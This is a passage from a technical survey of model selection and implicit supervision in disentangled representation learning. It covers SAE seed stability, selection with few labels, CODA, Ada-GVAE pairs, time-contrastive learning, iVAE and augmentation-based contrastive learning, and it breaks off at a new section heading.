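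The percentage depends on how matching features are counted. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, reports several measures. Under the looser one, a feature counts if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other SAE is above 0.7. The stricter one requires the encoder and decoder to give the same one-to-one match, with both similarities above 0.7.

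Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured agreement for each feature separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a close match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

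Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often, and more of them responded to surface details such as particular strings of letters.

Agreement also fell sharply in a useful control, where Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights and found far fewer stable features. Automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, so measuring agreement made it possible to detect a failure that would have been missed by judging only whether the explanations were plausible.

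But a feature that appears in only some runs may still be real. The unstable features of different runs lay in much the same subspace, as if each run had ended up with different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this could happen with real features by building artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Features in the plane were just as real but reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Keeping only the features that recur across seeds would have discarded most of them. *PhysSAE* (2026) takes a similar view of SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, treating a low average similarity between seeds, about 0.35, as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions.

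Choosing a type of SAE by agreement alone would also have a drawback. The ReLU version below encourages sparsity with a penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, HierarchicalTopK trains for several such numbers at once, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
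| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU version has the highest agreement across seeds but reconstructs the activations worst. Allowing TopK more active features improves reconstruction but lowers agreement. This resembles UDR's tendency to rank VAEs higher when they drop factors, since models that capture less can differ in fewer ways.

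Longer training did not eliminate unstable features, whose share in TopK SAEs levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling the features of several runs, removing near-duplicates and initializing a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. They have shown this only for dictionaries assembled from several runs, so the user still has to train SAEs with extra seeds.

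## Labels for training and for selection

A few labels can reveal a mistake that most of the runs share, which agreement between runs can't do. Suppose the white dot is one unit to the right of the centre. If the straight program made the picture, the true factors are (1, 0). If the diagonal program made it, they are about (0.71, 0.71), up to signs. The label differs between the two cases, so one labelled picture is enough to choose between the two encoders. The impossibility theorem therefore does not apply to anyone who also sees some of the factor values.

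Trained models differ in less obvious ways than these two encoders, so how many labels they need has to be determined by experiment. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models to find out, which would take a single P100 processor more than eight years.

### Choosing a model with 100 labels

The experiments used dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB, and assumed that either 100 or 1,000 images had labels. A hundred images are about 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. The labels came in four kinds, to imitate annotators who work quickly. Exact labels give the true value of every factor. Coarse labels sort each factor into at most five bins. Noisy labels replace each value with a random one 10% of the time. Partial labels cover only two factors, chosen at random.

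For each combination of data set, number of labels and kind of label, Locatello and colleagues drew five different sets of labelled pictures. For each set they trained β-VAEs, β-TCVAEs, FactorVAEs and DIP-VAE-Is with six regularisation strengths and six seeds, for a total of 23,040 models. They used the labels only to rank the finished models by MIG, DCI Disentanglement or SAP, not to train them. They could not rank models by the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, which require pictures generated to specification. They then checked the rankings against scores computed on 10,000 other labelled pictures.

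With 100 exact labels, the rankings by MIG and DCI Disentanglement agreed well with all the test scores except Modularity. The SAP rankings agreed much less. SAP trains a classifier to predict each factor from each single coordinate, and 100 examples are often too few for that. In Cars3D, the type of car has 183 possible values, so 100 labelled pictures leave at least 83 types without an example. With 1,000 labels, the SAP rankings improved considerably, while those by MIG and DCI Disentanglement improved only a little. The SAP rankings also improved when the 100 labels were coarse, since the classifier then had only five classes to tell apart.

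Coarse labels did not visibly harm selection, and noisy labels harmed it very little. Partial labels weakened the agreement more, though it stayed high. Locatello and colleagues therefore advise labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely.

This is consistent with the earlier sweep, where 100-example rankings were unstable, because a ranking can be too noisy to order similar models correctly and still separate good models from bad ones.

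### Training with the same labels

The labels could also go into the training loss. Locatello and colleagues added a third part to the usual loss of each method:

loss = VAE loss + unsupervised regulariser + γ × R

R = −Σᵢ [zᵢ log s(rᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − s(rᵢ))]

Here zᵢ is the true value of factor i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and rᵢ is the encoder's mean for coordinate i. The logistic function s(r) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ) maps the mean into the same range. R is an average over the labelled pictures, while the rest of the loss uses all of them, labelled or not. The weight γ sets the strength of the supervision.

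Suppose a factor has the value 0.75. Its contribution to R is smallest, at 0.56, when s(r) is also 0.75, which happens at r ≈ 1.10. The contribution rises to 0.69 at r = 0 and to 1.11 at r = −1.10. R ties each factor to the coordinate with the same index, so it fixes the rotation of the code and the order and direction of its axes. It does not constrain coordinates beyond the number of factors. Using a squared error instead of R worked significantly worse.

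For a fair comparison, they again trained 36 models per method and set of labels, this time with one seed and six values for each of the two regularisation weights. They used nine tenths of the labels for training and the remaining tenth to choose the model with the lowest R. With 100 labels, they therefore chose the model using only ten pictures.

In trials with a randomly chosen data set and test score, training with 100 exact labels beat using them only for selection 70.5% of the time. The rate was 67.5% with noisy labels, 64.8% with coarse labels and 50.0% with partial labels. But the results also depended on the score used for selection. The table shows how often training with labels beat selection by SAP or by MIG.

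| Method | SAP, 100 exact labels | MIG, 100 exact labels | MIG, 1,000 exact labels | MIG, 100 partial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 72.6% | 53.9% | 74.2% | 34.1% |
| FactorVAE | 71.5% | 64.5% | 75.2% | 46.4% |
| β-TCVAE | 79.5% | 58.5% | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| DIP-VAE-I | 81.6% | 64.9% | 74.8% | 48.4% |

Using labels for training looks best when compared with selection by SAP, which is a poor choice with 100 labels. Its lead over selection by MIG is modest, and for the β-VAE that lead is within the margin of error of 3 to 5 points. With partial labels, selection by MIG was the better use. The two approaches were also close on the later task of predicting the factors from the code, where, with 100 exact labels, training beat selection by MIG in 51% to 63% of trials, depending on the method.

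With 1,000 labels, supervised training gains an advantage over selection, which can only return a model that is already in the pool. MIG ranks models well with 100 labels, so another 900 improve selection little. Training can use them to reach models that unsupervised training seldom finds. Training with 1,000 labels often beat even the unsupervised models that had the highest MIG on the 10,000 test pictures.

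The unlabelled pictures still helped. Locatello and colleagues trained another 240 encoders on the labelled pictures alone, with no decoder, and these did worse on SmallNORB than either approach.

R also assumes that the order of a factor's values is meaningful, as it is for size and position. To test how much this assumption helped, the order of each factor's values was shuffled before training, so that a large object might get a value between those of two small ones. With 100 labels, training then beat selection by MIG in only 31% to 40% of trials. Selection by MIG doesn't depend on the assumption, because MIG ignores the order of the values.

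### What to do with a small labelling budget

When about 100 labels are available, these results favour labelling as many factors as possible in rough categories and using the labels to rank the models by MIG or DCI Disentanglement. Including the labels in the training loss is worth trying if they cover all the factors and the values have a natural order. With 1,000 labels, including them in the loss is usually the better choice. Both approaches still require training a few dozen models.

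These uses of labels assume that annotators can see and name the factors. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not work for data people can't interpret. Even a biologist may not see the differences that matter in microscope images of cells, and nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model's activations. The success with partial labels does not remove this limit, because the two labelled factors came from a complete list and the pictures were artificial, with factors that vary independently. An annotator with real data may not know that some factor exists.

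Labels also carry the annotator's choice among equally valid descriptions, such as hue or the amounts of red, green and blue light.

### Supervision that goes undeclared

Researchers usually call a method unsupervised if its training loss uses no labels. But someone chose the hyperparameters, and perhaps which training run to keep, and often used knowledge of the factors to do it.

The clearest case of using labels for selection is tuning on a disentanglement score, as in the comparisons by Hsu and colleagues and by Nelson and colleagues. The more models a team tries, the more this inflates its method's score. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 36 runs is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is about 1.0 above it. Two equally good methods could therefore appear about one standard deviation apart because one team trained more models.

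Choosing a model by inspecting traversals by eye is also supervision. A person who looks through 36 models and keeps the one where a single coordinate changes only the size has to know what size is, and supplies much the same information as a label would. Locatello and colleagues argue that researchers should make such supervision explicit. Other people can count labels and use them to repeat the selection, which is hard to do with one person's impression of a set of pictures.

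Settings borrowed from a labelled benchmark use its labels indirectly. If a paper's default is β = 4 because that value scored well on dSprites, the dSprites labels helped to choose it. This kind of transfer helped only a little in the sweep, but a method that relies on it has not solved selection without labels.

Researchers also use labels to select models outside disentanglement. Unsupervised domain adaptation tries to adapt a model to a new kind of data, say from photographs to sketches, without labels for the new data. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* that its successful methods depend heavily on labelled validation sets to choose among models.

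### An openly declared case

Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* that they tune their model, LANCA, using the true factors. LANCA is an autoencoder for factors that cause one another. In their Pendulum data set, for example, the angle of a pendulum and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. LANCA assumes that each factor is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

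This assumption is not enough to identify the factors. Suppose s₁ causes s₂ through s₂ = h(s₁) + n, where n is noise. An encoder could output s₁ and n = s₂ − h(s₁). These outputs are independent, so they satisfy the assumption with no causal link between them, but the second is not s₂. Ong and colleagues give this counterexample themselves and rely on training to avoid such solutions in practice.

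They call their selection method "oracle validation". It has three stages:

1. Train many hyperparameter settings for 100 epochs with one seed each, and keep the three best.
2. Train those three for 200 epochs with three seeds each, and keep the setting with the best average.
3. Train that setting for up to 1,000 epochs with ten seeds, and report the average.

On Pendulum and Flow (a simulation of water running out of a container), the "best" β-VAE and FactorVAE models were those with the highest mutual information gap (MIG). The "best" causal models were those with the most mutual information between coordinates and their matching factors. On CANDLE, a set of realistic rendered scenes, "best" meant the highest unconfoundedness, which measures the extent to which different factors occupy separate coordinates.

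The main comparison was with CausalVAE, trained without its usual labels. On Flow, LANCA's coordinates shared 1.12 units of information with their matching factors, against 0.38 for CausalVAE. On Pendulum, both scored about 1.0. LANCA's causal graphs averaged fewer wrong links than CausalVAE's, with 4.0 against 5.3 on Pendulum and 4.3 against 4.9 on Flow. On CANDLE, LANCA's unconfoundedness was 0.52 and CausalVAE's was 0.43, though the same measure was used to choose the settings.

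The experiments also used knowledge of the factors in other ways. On Pendulum and Flow, every model had four coordinates because there are four true factors. On CANDLE, every model's loss used boxes that mark where the object is.

Ong and colleagues defend oracle validation because they want to compare what the models are capable of, not the rules for selecting them. That is a reasonable aim, and because they average over ten seeds, they use the labels to choose a setting and not a lucky run. Still, the comparison shows only that LANCA can succeed when somebody who knows the factors tunes it, not that a user could make it succeed without labels. Two methods may even rank differently for such a user. For example, method A might score 0.8 at one of its ten settings and 0.3 at the other nine, while method B scores 0.6 at all of them. A ranks higher under oracle validation, by 0.8 to 0.6, but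 a user who picks a setting at random can expect 0.35 from A and 0.6 from B.

This matters for a method like LANCA, whose search space for the two simulations contains hundreds of thousands of combinations of settings, compared with 18 for the β-VAE. Ong and colleagues sampled LANCA's combinations at random. A larger space may contain better settings, but it also gives a user without labels more chances to choose poor ones.

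In *AgentSSL*, Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs that train image classifiers from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. They report "oracle performance", the test accuracy of the best program the agents found, separately from "selection regret", the accuracy lost by keeping the program chosen by a practical rule instead. The agents' oracle performance beat the best human-designed method in 8 of 12 settings. In one of those settings, which used photographs of retinas, the best program reached 73% accuracy, but the one chosen using a small held-out set of labels scored 47 percentage points lower. The researchers expect selection regret to grow as agents produce more programs to choose from.

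The few-labels study suggests a compromise for disentanglement. Researchers could tune each method with 100 labelled pictures and report the result on the full set of labels. This would show what a user with only about that many labels can achieve, at least where the factors are visible.

### Letting the models choose what to label

So far the labelled pictures have been a random sample, which may include many that all the candidate models treat alike. Labelling those pictures does not help to choose between the models. CODA, Kay and colleagues' method, uses agreement and disagreement between models to decide which examples a person should label. It selects among classifiers that have already made predictions for the same unlabelled examples.

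CODA first adds up the predictions of all the models to get a consensus label for each example. It compares each model with the consensus to make a first estimate of its confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class when another class is true. From these tables it computes the probability that each model is the most accurate. It then asks for the label that should reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most, updates the tables, and repeats. The expected gain from labelling example x is

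gain(x) = H(P) − Σ_c p(c | x) × H(P_c)

P is the set of current probabilities that each model is best, H is its entropy, and P_c is what P would become if the label were c. Suppose two models are equally likely to be best, so the entropy is 1 bit. If they disagree about an example and either label would shift the odds to 80:20, labelling it would reduce the entropy to 0.72 bits, a gain of 0.28 bits. Labelling an example on which two similar models agree would produce almost no gain.

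Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 selection tasks with more than 3,500 models for images and text. CODA found a model whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best model's with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. It had the lowest total regret of six methods over the first 100 labels on 18 of the tasks.

Like UDR, CODA initially assumes that the majority is right, but it can use labels to correct the majority. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, consensus alone selected a model 14.8 points below the best, while CODA had found the best model after 50 labels.

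The correction can also fail. On CoLA, which tests whether models can recognize grammatical sentences, the model CODA chose scored 0.4 points below the best one after 50 labels and 56 points below it after 100. CODA had switched to a model that gives the same answer for every sentence, because it underestimated how unequal the two classes were. Lin and colleagues saw similar jumps in their own tests, including a retina task in which CODA found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then switched to one about 30% less accurate after 40.

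They also compared two ways to use a fixed labelling budget. The first was to train on all the labels and select the program with a label-free score. The second was to train on half the labels and use the other half for selection. The table shows how many points of accuracy the second option gained or lost.

| Data set | CODA chooses what to label | Random labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Textures (DTD) | −2.5 | −4.7 |
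| Scenes (SUN397) | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| Aerial images (RESISC45) | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| Retinas | +21.2 | +26.1 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | −29.1 | −5.8 |
| Driving scenes (KITTI) | +14.6 | +10.0 |

Using labels for selection raised accuracy where the label-free score led to a poor model and lowered it where the score led to a good one. Labelling random examples did about as well as CODA overall and avoided CODA's large loss on CLEVR, so having some labels for selection seems to matter more here than choosing cleverly which examples to label.

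Later work extends the idea from classifiers to language models. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) label the prompts on which the models most likely to be the best give the most dissimilar answers. In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach for prompts that arrive one at a time.

None of these methods can be applied directly to encoders. Two classifiers that both output "heart" agree, but the third coordinate of one encoder need not mean the same as the third coordinate of another, so the encoders' outputs cannot be combined into a consensus. One could train a classifier on top of each encoder and use CODA to choose among the classifiers. That would require labels for training as well as for selection, and it would find the best encoder for naming shapes, which may be one that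 discards information about rotation.

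## Supervision from pairs, time and augmentation

Pairs of pictures, like labels, can distinguish the straight program from the diagonal one. Suppose each program now makes pictures of the white dot in pairs, drawing a new value for one of its two factors and keeping the other. The dot moves horizontally or vertically within a pair from the straight program, and along a diagonal within a pair from the diagonal program. The single pictures still look the same, so the impossibility theorem still applies to them, but a few pairs are enough to show which program made them. This information comes from how someone collected the pictures, without any labelling, and researchers call it weak or implicit supervision.

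### Pairs that share some factors

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, by Locatello, Poole and colleagues, turns this idea into a model of how pairs arise:

1. Draw d independent factors z and render the first picture, x₁ = g(z).
2. Choose at random a set S of d − k factors to share.
3. Keep the factors in S, draw new values for the other k, and render the second picture with the same g.

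The learner receives the two pictures but not S. Locatello and colleagues proved that this model is identifiable if the factors are continuous, g is smooth and invertible with a smooth inverse, and k is fixed and known. The shared set S must also vary enough that, for every factor i, two independent draws of S have some chance of having only i in common. Any model of the same form that reproduces the distribution of pairs then gives each factor its own coordinate, although the coordinates may be in a different order and each may be a nonlinear rescaling of its factor.

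The proof first fixes S, the set of factors that a pair shares. Coordinates that stay the same within every pair can depend only on the shared factors, and the remaining coordinates only on the changed ones, so the code splits into two blocks. Other choices of S give different splits. If some pairs share size and colour, and others share colour and shape, colour is the only factor in both sets and must have its own coordinate.

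Taken literally, the condition on S excludes the easiest case, in which only one factor changes per pair. With five factors, for example, any two shared sets of four have at least three factors in common. The idea of the proof still works, because the block of changed factors contains a single factor. But if two factors always change together, no pair can separate them.

### How Ada-GVAE works

In practice, nobody knows k, and it may vary from pair to pair. An older method, the Group-VAE (GVAE), requires someone to specify which factors each pair shares. Ada-GVAE, the adaptive version, estimates this during training:

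1. Encode both pictures, which gives each picture a mean and a variance for every coordinate.
2. For each coordinate i, compute δᵢ, the KL divergence between the two pictures' distributions.
3. Set the threshold τ = ½ (max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
4. Treat every coordinate with δᵢ < τ as shared. Give both pictures the average of their two means and the average of their two variances in that coordinate, and leave the other coordinates alone.
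5. Decode both codes and add up the β-VAE losses of the two pictures.

Suppose two dSprites pictures show the same heart at different sizes and horizontal positions. A five-coordinate encoder gives these divergences:

| Coordinate | Vertical position | Rotation | Horizontal position | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.4 |

The threshold is ½ (5.9 + 0.1) = 3.0, so Ada-GVAE averages vertical position, rotation and shape. If the two means for vertical position are 0.50 and 0.54, both become 0.52. Horizontal position and size keep their separate values.

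Ada-GVAE can miss a small change if its divergence falls below the threshold. If the divergences were 0, 0, 5.9, 0 and, for size, 2.4, the threshold would be 2.95. Ada-GVAE would then average size too, and the decoder would have to draw both hearts at the same intermediate size. This can happen even with a perfectly disentangled encoder, so Locatello and colleagues overstate when they write that the rule always finds the right number of changed factors for such an encoder. The rule also assumes that at least one factor stayed the same.

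### The study of 15,000 models

To test the method, they trained 6,000 models on pairs from dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D, using six values of β and ten seeds. The models were Ada-GVAEs, GVAEs, and the two versions of a similar method that multiplies the distributions together. They compared these with 9,000 unsupervised models that used the same methods, settings and 50 seeds as the earlier sweep.

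The table shows median scores when the number of changed factors varied at random from pair to pair. The unsupervised columns give the best median among the six methods.

| Data set | DCI Disentanglement: unsupervised | Ada-GVAE | MIG: unsupervised | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
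| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

DCI Disentanglement rose substantially on four data sets but barely on SmallNORB. On MPI3D, the best unsupervised method had a marginally higher MIG. The comparison somewhat favors Ada-GVAE, because its models had gone through a selection step and the unsupervised models had not. But Ada-GVAE remained competitive even against the best unsupervised models, selected using labels.

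Ada-GVAE did best when only one factor changed per pair, and its results came closer to those of an ordinary β-VAE as more factors changed. Training on pairs also does not remove the dependence on the reconstruction loss, since Ada-GVAE was one of the methods that did badly on Michlo and colleagues' pictures of non-overlapping squares.

### Selecting models by paired reconstruction error

Locatello and colleagues selected their models without labels, using the reconstruction error of both pictures, computed from the codes after averaging and without the KL terms. This error correlated consistently with the disentanglement scores, as did the full training loss. The reconstruction error also correlated with the unfairness of later predictions as strongly as the disentanglement scores did, and models with a lower error generally supported more accurate classifiers.

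Reconstruction error did not help with selection in the sweep of models trained on single pictures, but it can help with Ada-GVAE, which averages the coordinates that change little between the two pictures in a pair. Suppose the white dot moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), so that only its horizontal position changes. An encoder aligned with the factors changes one coordinate by 1 and the other by 0, so averaging the second coordinate loses nothing. If the encoder's axes are turned by 30 degrees, the coordinates change by 0.87 and 0.5. With equal noise, the divergences are in the ratio 0.75 to 0.25, so Ada-GVAE still averages the second coordinate, and the decoder draws each dot 0.25 away from its true place. An ordinary VAE, which does not average, reconstructs the dots equally well from either encoder.

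However, the threshold does not penalize the diagonal encoder, because at 45 degrees both coordinates change by the same amount and neither falls below the threshold. Someone who knows that exactly one factor changes can fix this by averaging all the coordinates except the one with the largest divergence. The diagonal encoder would then misplace each dot by 0.35.

Another reason for caution is that some of the correlation may come from β alone. The criterion usually selected β = 1, the lowest value tested and the best in most cases, and weaker regularisation tends to reduce reconstruction error in any VAE. That part of the correlation would help someone choose β but not choose among ten seeds with the same β.

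### Scores that need pairs instead of labels

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two properties that can be tested with pairs. An encoder is consistent for size if its size coordinate stays the same whenever size does, even if other factors change. It is restrictive for size if changing size alone leaves all the other coordinates unchanged. An encoder disentangles size if it is both consistent and restrictive for size.

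Suppose one coordinate encodes size and another encodes size plus horizontal position. The encoder is consistent for size because the first coordinate depends only on size, but it is not restrictive because enlarging the object also changes the second coordinate.

The consistency score is

1 − (average squared change in pairs that share the factor) / (average squared change in random pairs)

where both averages are for the factor's own coordinate. If a size coordinate has an average squared change of 0.1 between pictures of equally large objects and 2.0 between random pictures, its score is 0.95. Computing this requires pairs that are known to share size, but nobody has to measure the size. This can be much easier than labelling. Shu and colleagues give the example of photographing different people in the same pair of glasses, which avoids having to define styles of glasses.

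They also proved which pairs guarantee which property. A model that reproduces the distribution of pairs sharing a factor must be consistent for that factor, but it need not be restrictive. If the pairs instead differ only in that factor, the model must be restrictive but need not be consistent. Guarantees can be combined, so consistency for every factor implies full disentanglement. A guarantee counts only if it holds for every generating process in a broad class, so it cannot depend on a helpful inductive bias.

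Shu and colleagues trained 864 GANs on 3D Shapes, each supervised for either the consistency or the restrictiveness of one factor. Across these models, the two properties were strongly correlated, though neither implies the other. They attribute the correlation to inductive bias, and suspect that this bias led earlier researchers to believe that pairs sharing a factor were enough to disentangle it. Among the released models from the large sweep, they found some that had one property but not the other for object colour.

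Anyone with suitable pairs could rank trained encoders by these scores, but they would need to know which factor each pair shares, which Ada-GVAE's criterion doesn't require. They would also need to check separately how much information the code contains, because a coordinate that records only a person's age group can still be perfectly consistent for age.

### Time-contrastive learning

At the party with several microphones, each guest is louder at some times than at others. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, use such changes to recover the sources from a nonlinear mixture:

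1. Cut the recording into segments and label each moment with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to predict this number from the recorded signals x at that moment.
3. Keep the network's last hidden layer, h(x), as the representation.
4. Apply linear independent component analysis to h(x).

To see why this works, suppose that in segment τ the log-density of source i is λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) plus a constant. The function q is the same in every segment, but the strength λ changes. With unlimited data, the best classifier learns how the log-density of x in each segment differs from its log-density in segment 1. The mixing function adds the same term to both, so the term cancels, leaving

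Σᵢ (λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)) q(sᵢ) = w_τ · h(x) + constant

where w_τ contains the classifier's weights for segment τ. Each segment after the first gives one equation. Together they determine every q(sᵢ) if the table of differences λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1) has full column rank, which takes at least one more segment than there are sources. The features h(x) are then a linear mixture of the q(sᵢ), which linear ICA can separate.

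For Gaussian sources whose variance changes between segments, q(s) = −s²/2 and λ is 1 divided by the variance. If two sources have variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4) in three segments, the differences in λ from the first segment are (−0.75, 0) and (0, −0.75), and the condition holds. If the variances always rise together, as in (1, 1), (4, 4) and (9, 9), the two columns of differences are identical and the condition fails. The joint distribution of the sources is then circular in every segment, so the data don't determine the axes.

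In simulations with 20 sources, the method recovered them reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, where the other methods failed. Recovery improved with more segments and worsened with more complicated mixtures. Hyvärinen and Morioka also applied the method to magnetic recordings of brain activity in nine resting volunteers. A classifier identified whether the volunteers were resting or were hearing, seeing or feeling something more accurately with the learned features than with features from the other methods.

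Hyvärinen and Morioka also had to decide which changes in the brain recordings mattered. A single classifier for all the sessions mainly learned technical differences between them, so they gave each person and session a separate final layer.

### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem and colleagues brought the same idea to VAEs. In their identifiable VAE (iVAE), the prior depends on an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a time segment or a class label:

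p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) × p(z₂ | u) × … × p(zₙ | u)

The factors must be independent given u, but they may be correlated in the data as a whole. If each of the n factors has k distribution parameters that vary with u, the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u at which the parameters vary independently enough. Five factors whose means and variances both change would require 11 values. If the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, the rotation remains unknown, because one can rotate the means along with the factors.

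In a simulation with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, the iVAE's codes had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in a proof and withdrew their claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations.

Because of the theorem, likelihood can help select models in a way it can't for ordinary VAEs. A model that perfectly fits the distribution of x for every u must have the right factors, up to the remaining ambiguities. Khemakhem and colleagues mention the bound on the likelihood as a tool for model selection. Nielsen and colleagues' results for classifiers suggest some caution when the fit is close but not perfect.

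The accuracy of a time-contrastive classifier is a less reliable guide to whether the sources have been separated. Khemakhem and colleagues built data in which one recorded signal was enough to identify the segment. The classifier reached high accuracy without separating the sources, whereas the iVAE recovered them.

Choosing the auxiliary variable u is also a selection problem. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) includes tests on Flow, the simulated water container. Using every observed source as an auxiliary variable made the water level and hole size dependent, and the model entangled them. Once the outflow rate is known, for example, a low water level becomes evidence of a large hole. Selecting a suitable auxiliary variable improved disentanglement.

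### Augmentation as a choice of what to ignore

Most photographs don't come in pairs, so researchers make pairs using augmentations, which are random alterations such as crops, flips or changes of colour. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR train an encoder to give similar codes to two altered views of the same photograph and dissimilar codes to views of different photographs.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the factors that augmentation never changes the content, and those it may change the style. They analyse an encoder g that minimises

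E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the altered picture and H is the entropy of the codes. The first term penalises any information about style, because style can differ between the two views. The second rewards codes that are spread out, so it pays to keep all the content. They show that SimCLR's loss approximates this one when the number of comparison pictures is large.

They proved that the best encoder captures all the content and none of the style. The proof assumes that the process generating the images is smooth and invertible, that every style factor has some chance of changing, and that the code has as many coordinates as there are content factors. The factors may depend on one another, and content may cause style. But the theorem recovers the content only as a block, within which the coordinates can mix the factors in any invertible way.

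*Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) overlooks this distinction. It pairs trajectories of the same physical system that start from different initial conditions, so every pair shares all the factors that describe the system. The paper cites the 2020 theorem on pairs as a guarantee that each factor gets its own coordinate, up to order and sign, but that theorem requires the set of shared factors to vary between pairs. If all the factors are always shared, any entangled version of them is shared too, so the pairs can at best separate the system's properties from the initial conditions.

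Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested what real augmentations remove by rendering pictures of seven kinds of object with known factors and training SimCLR-style encoders on them. The table shows how well they could predict each factor from the code, measured by accuracy for object class (chance is 0.14) and by the share of variance explained for the other factors.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
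|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

With small crops alone, the code contained the background hue and nothing about the object. Adding colour distortion removed the hue from the code, and the object's class became perfectly predictable from it.

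None of these augmentations changes the class, so in theory every encoder should have kept it. When von Kügelgen and colleagues made pairs by changing the true hues, positions or rotations in the renderer, the class was always perfectly predictable. Altering the finished image is less precise. For example, rotating it also moves the object, and colour distortion produces colour combinations that never occur in the original pictures. The size of the code also mattered in simulations, where a code that was too small held a mixture of content factors and one that was too large used the spare coordinates for style.

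### Whether this is less than supervision

Pairs, time and augmentation take less work than labels. Nobody has to name a factor or measure its value, and a video camera records the order of its frames automatically. Training Ada-GVAE does not even require knowing how many factors changed between the two observations in a pair.

But somebody still has to know that only a few factors change within each pair. In the study of 15,000 models, the researchers made the pairs by changing entries in the true list of factors. How many factors a change involves depends on what that list contains. Repainting a wall from red to cyan changes one factor if the list contains hue, but three if it contains the amounts of red, green and blue light. Whoever decides how to collect the pairs therefore influences which description the encoder will learn.

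Wrong information about what changed within a pair can make disentanglement worse. When Locatello and colleagues gave GVAE information about only one changed factor in pairs where others had changed too, its disentanglement scores fell significantly. Pairs also provide no information about a factor that never varies, such as the camera's angle in a video from a fixed camera.

Augmentation requires a similar judgement. Colour distortion is suitable for sorting chairs by shape but not for checking whether tomatoes are ripe. von Kügelgen and colleagues say that designing augmentations is arguably a form of weak supervision, and they urge particular care in medical imaging, where an alteration may remove what a doctor needs to see. Jung and colleagues choose a rule for mixing images to suit the factors they want, and acknowledge that their method, like most earlier ones, assumes these factors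 are known in advance.

Methods that use pairs, time or augmentation require less work than labelling, but they are still supervised. They rely on an assumption about how the data arose instead of on labelled factor values, and their guarantees hold only if that assumption is true.

### Video, sound and air quality

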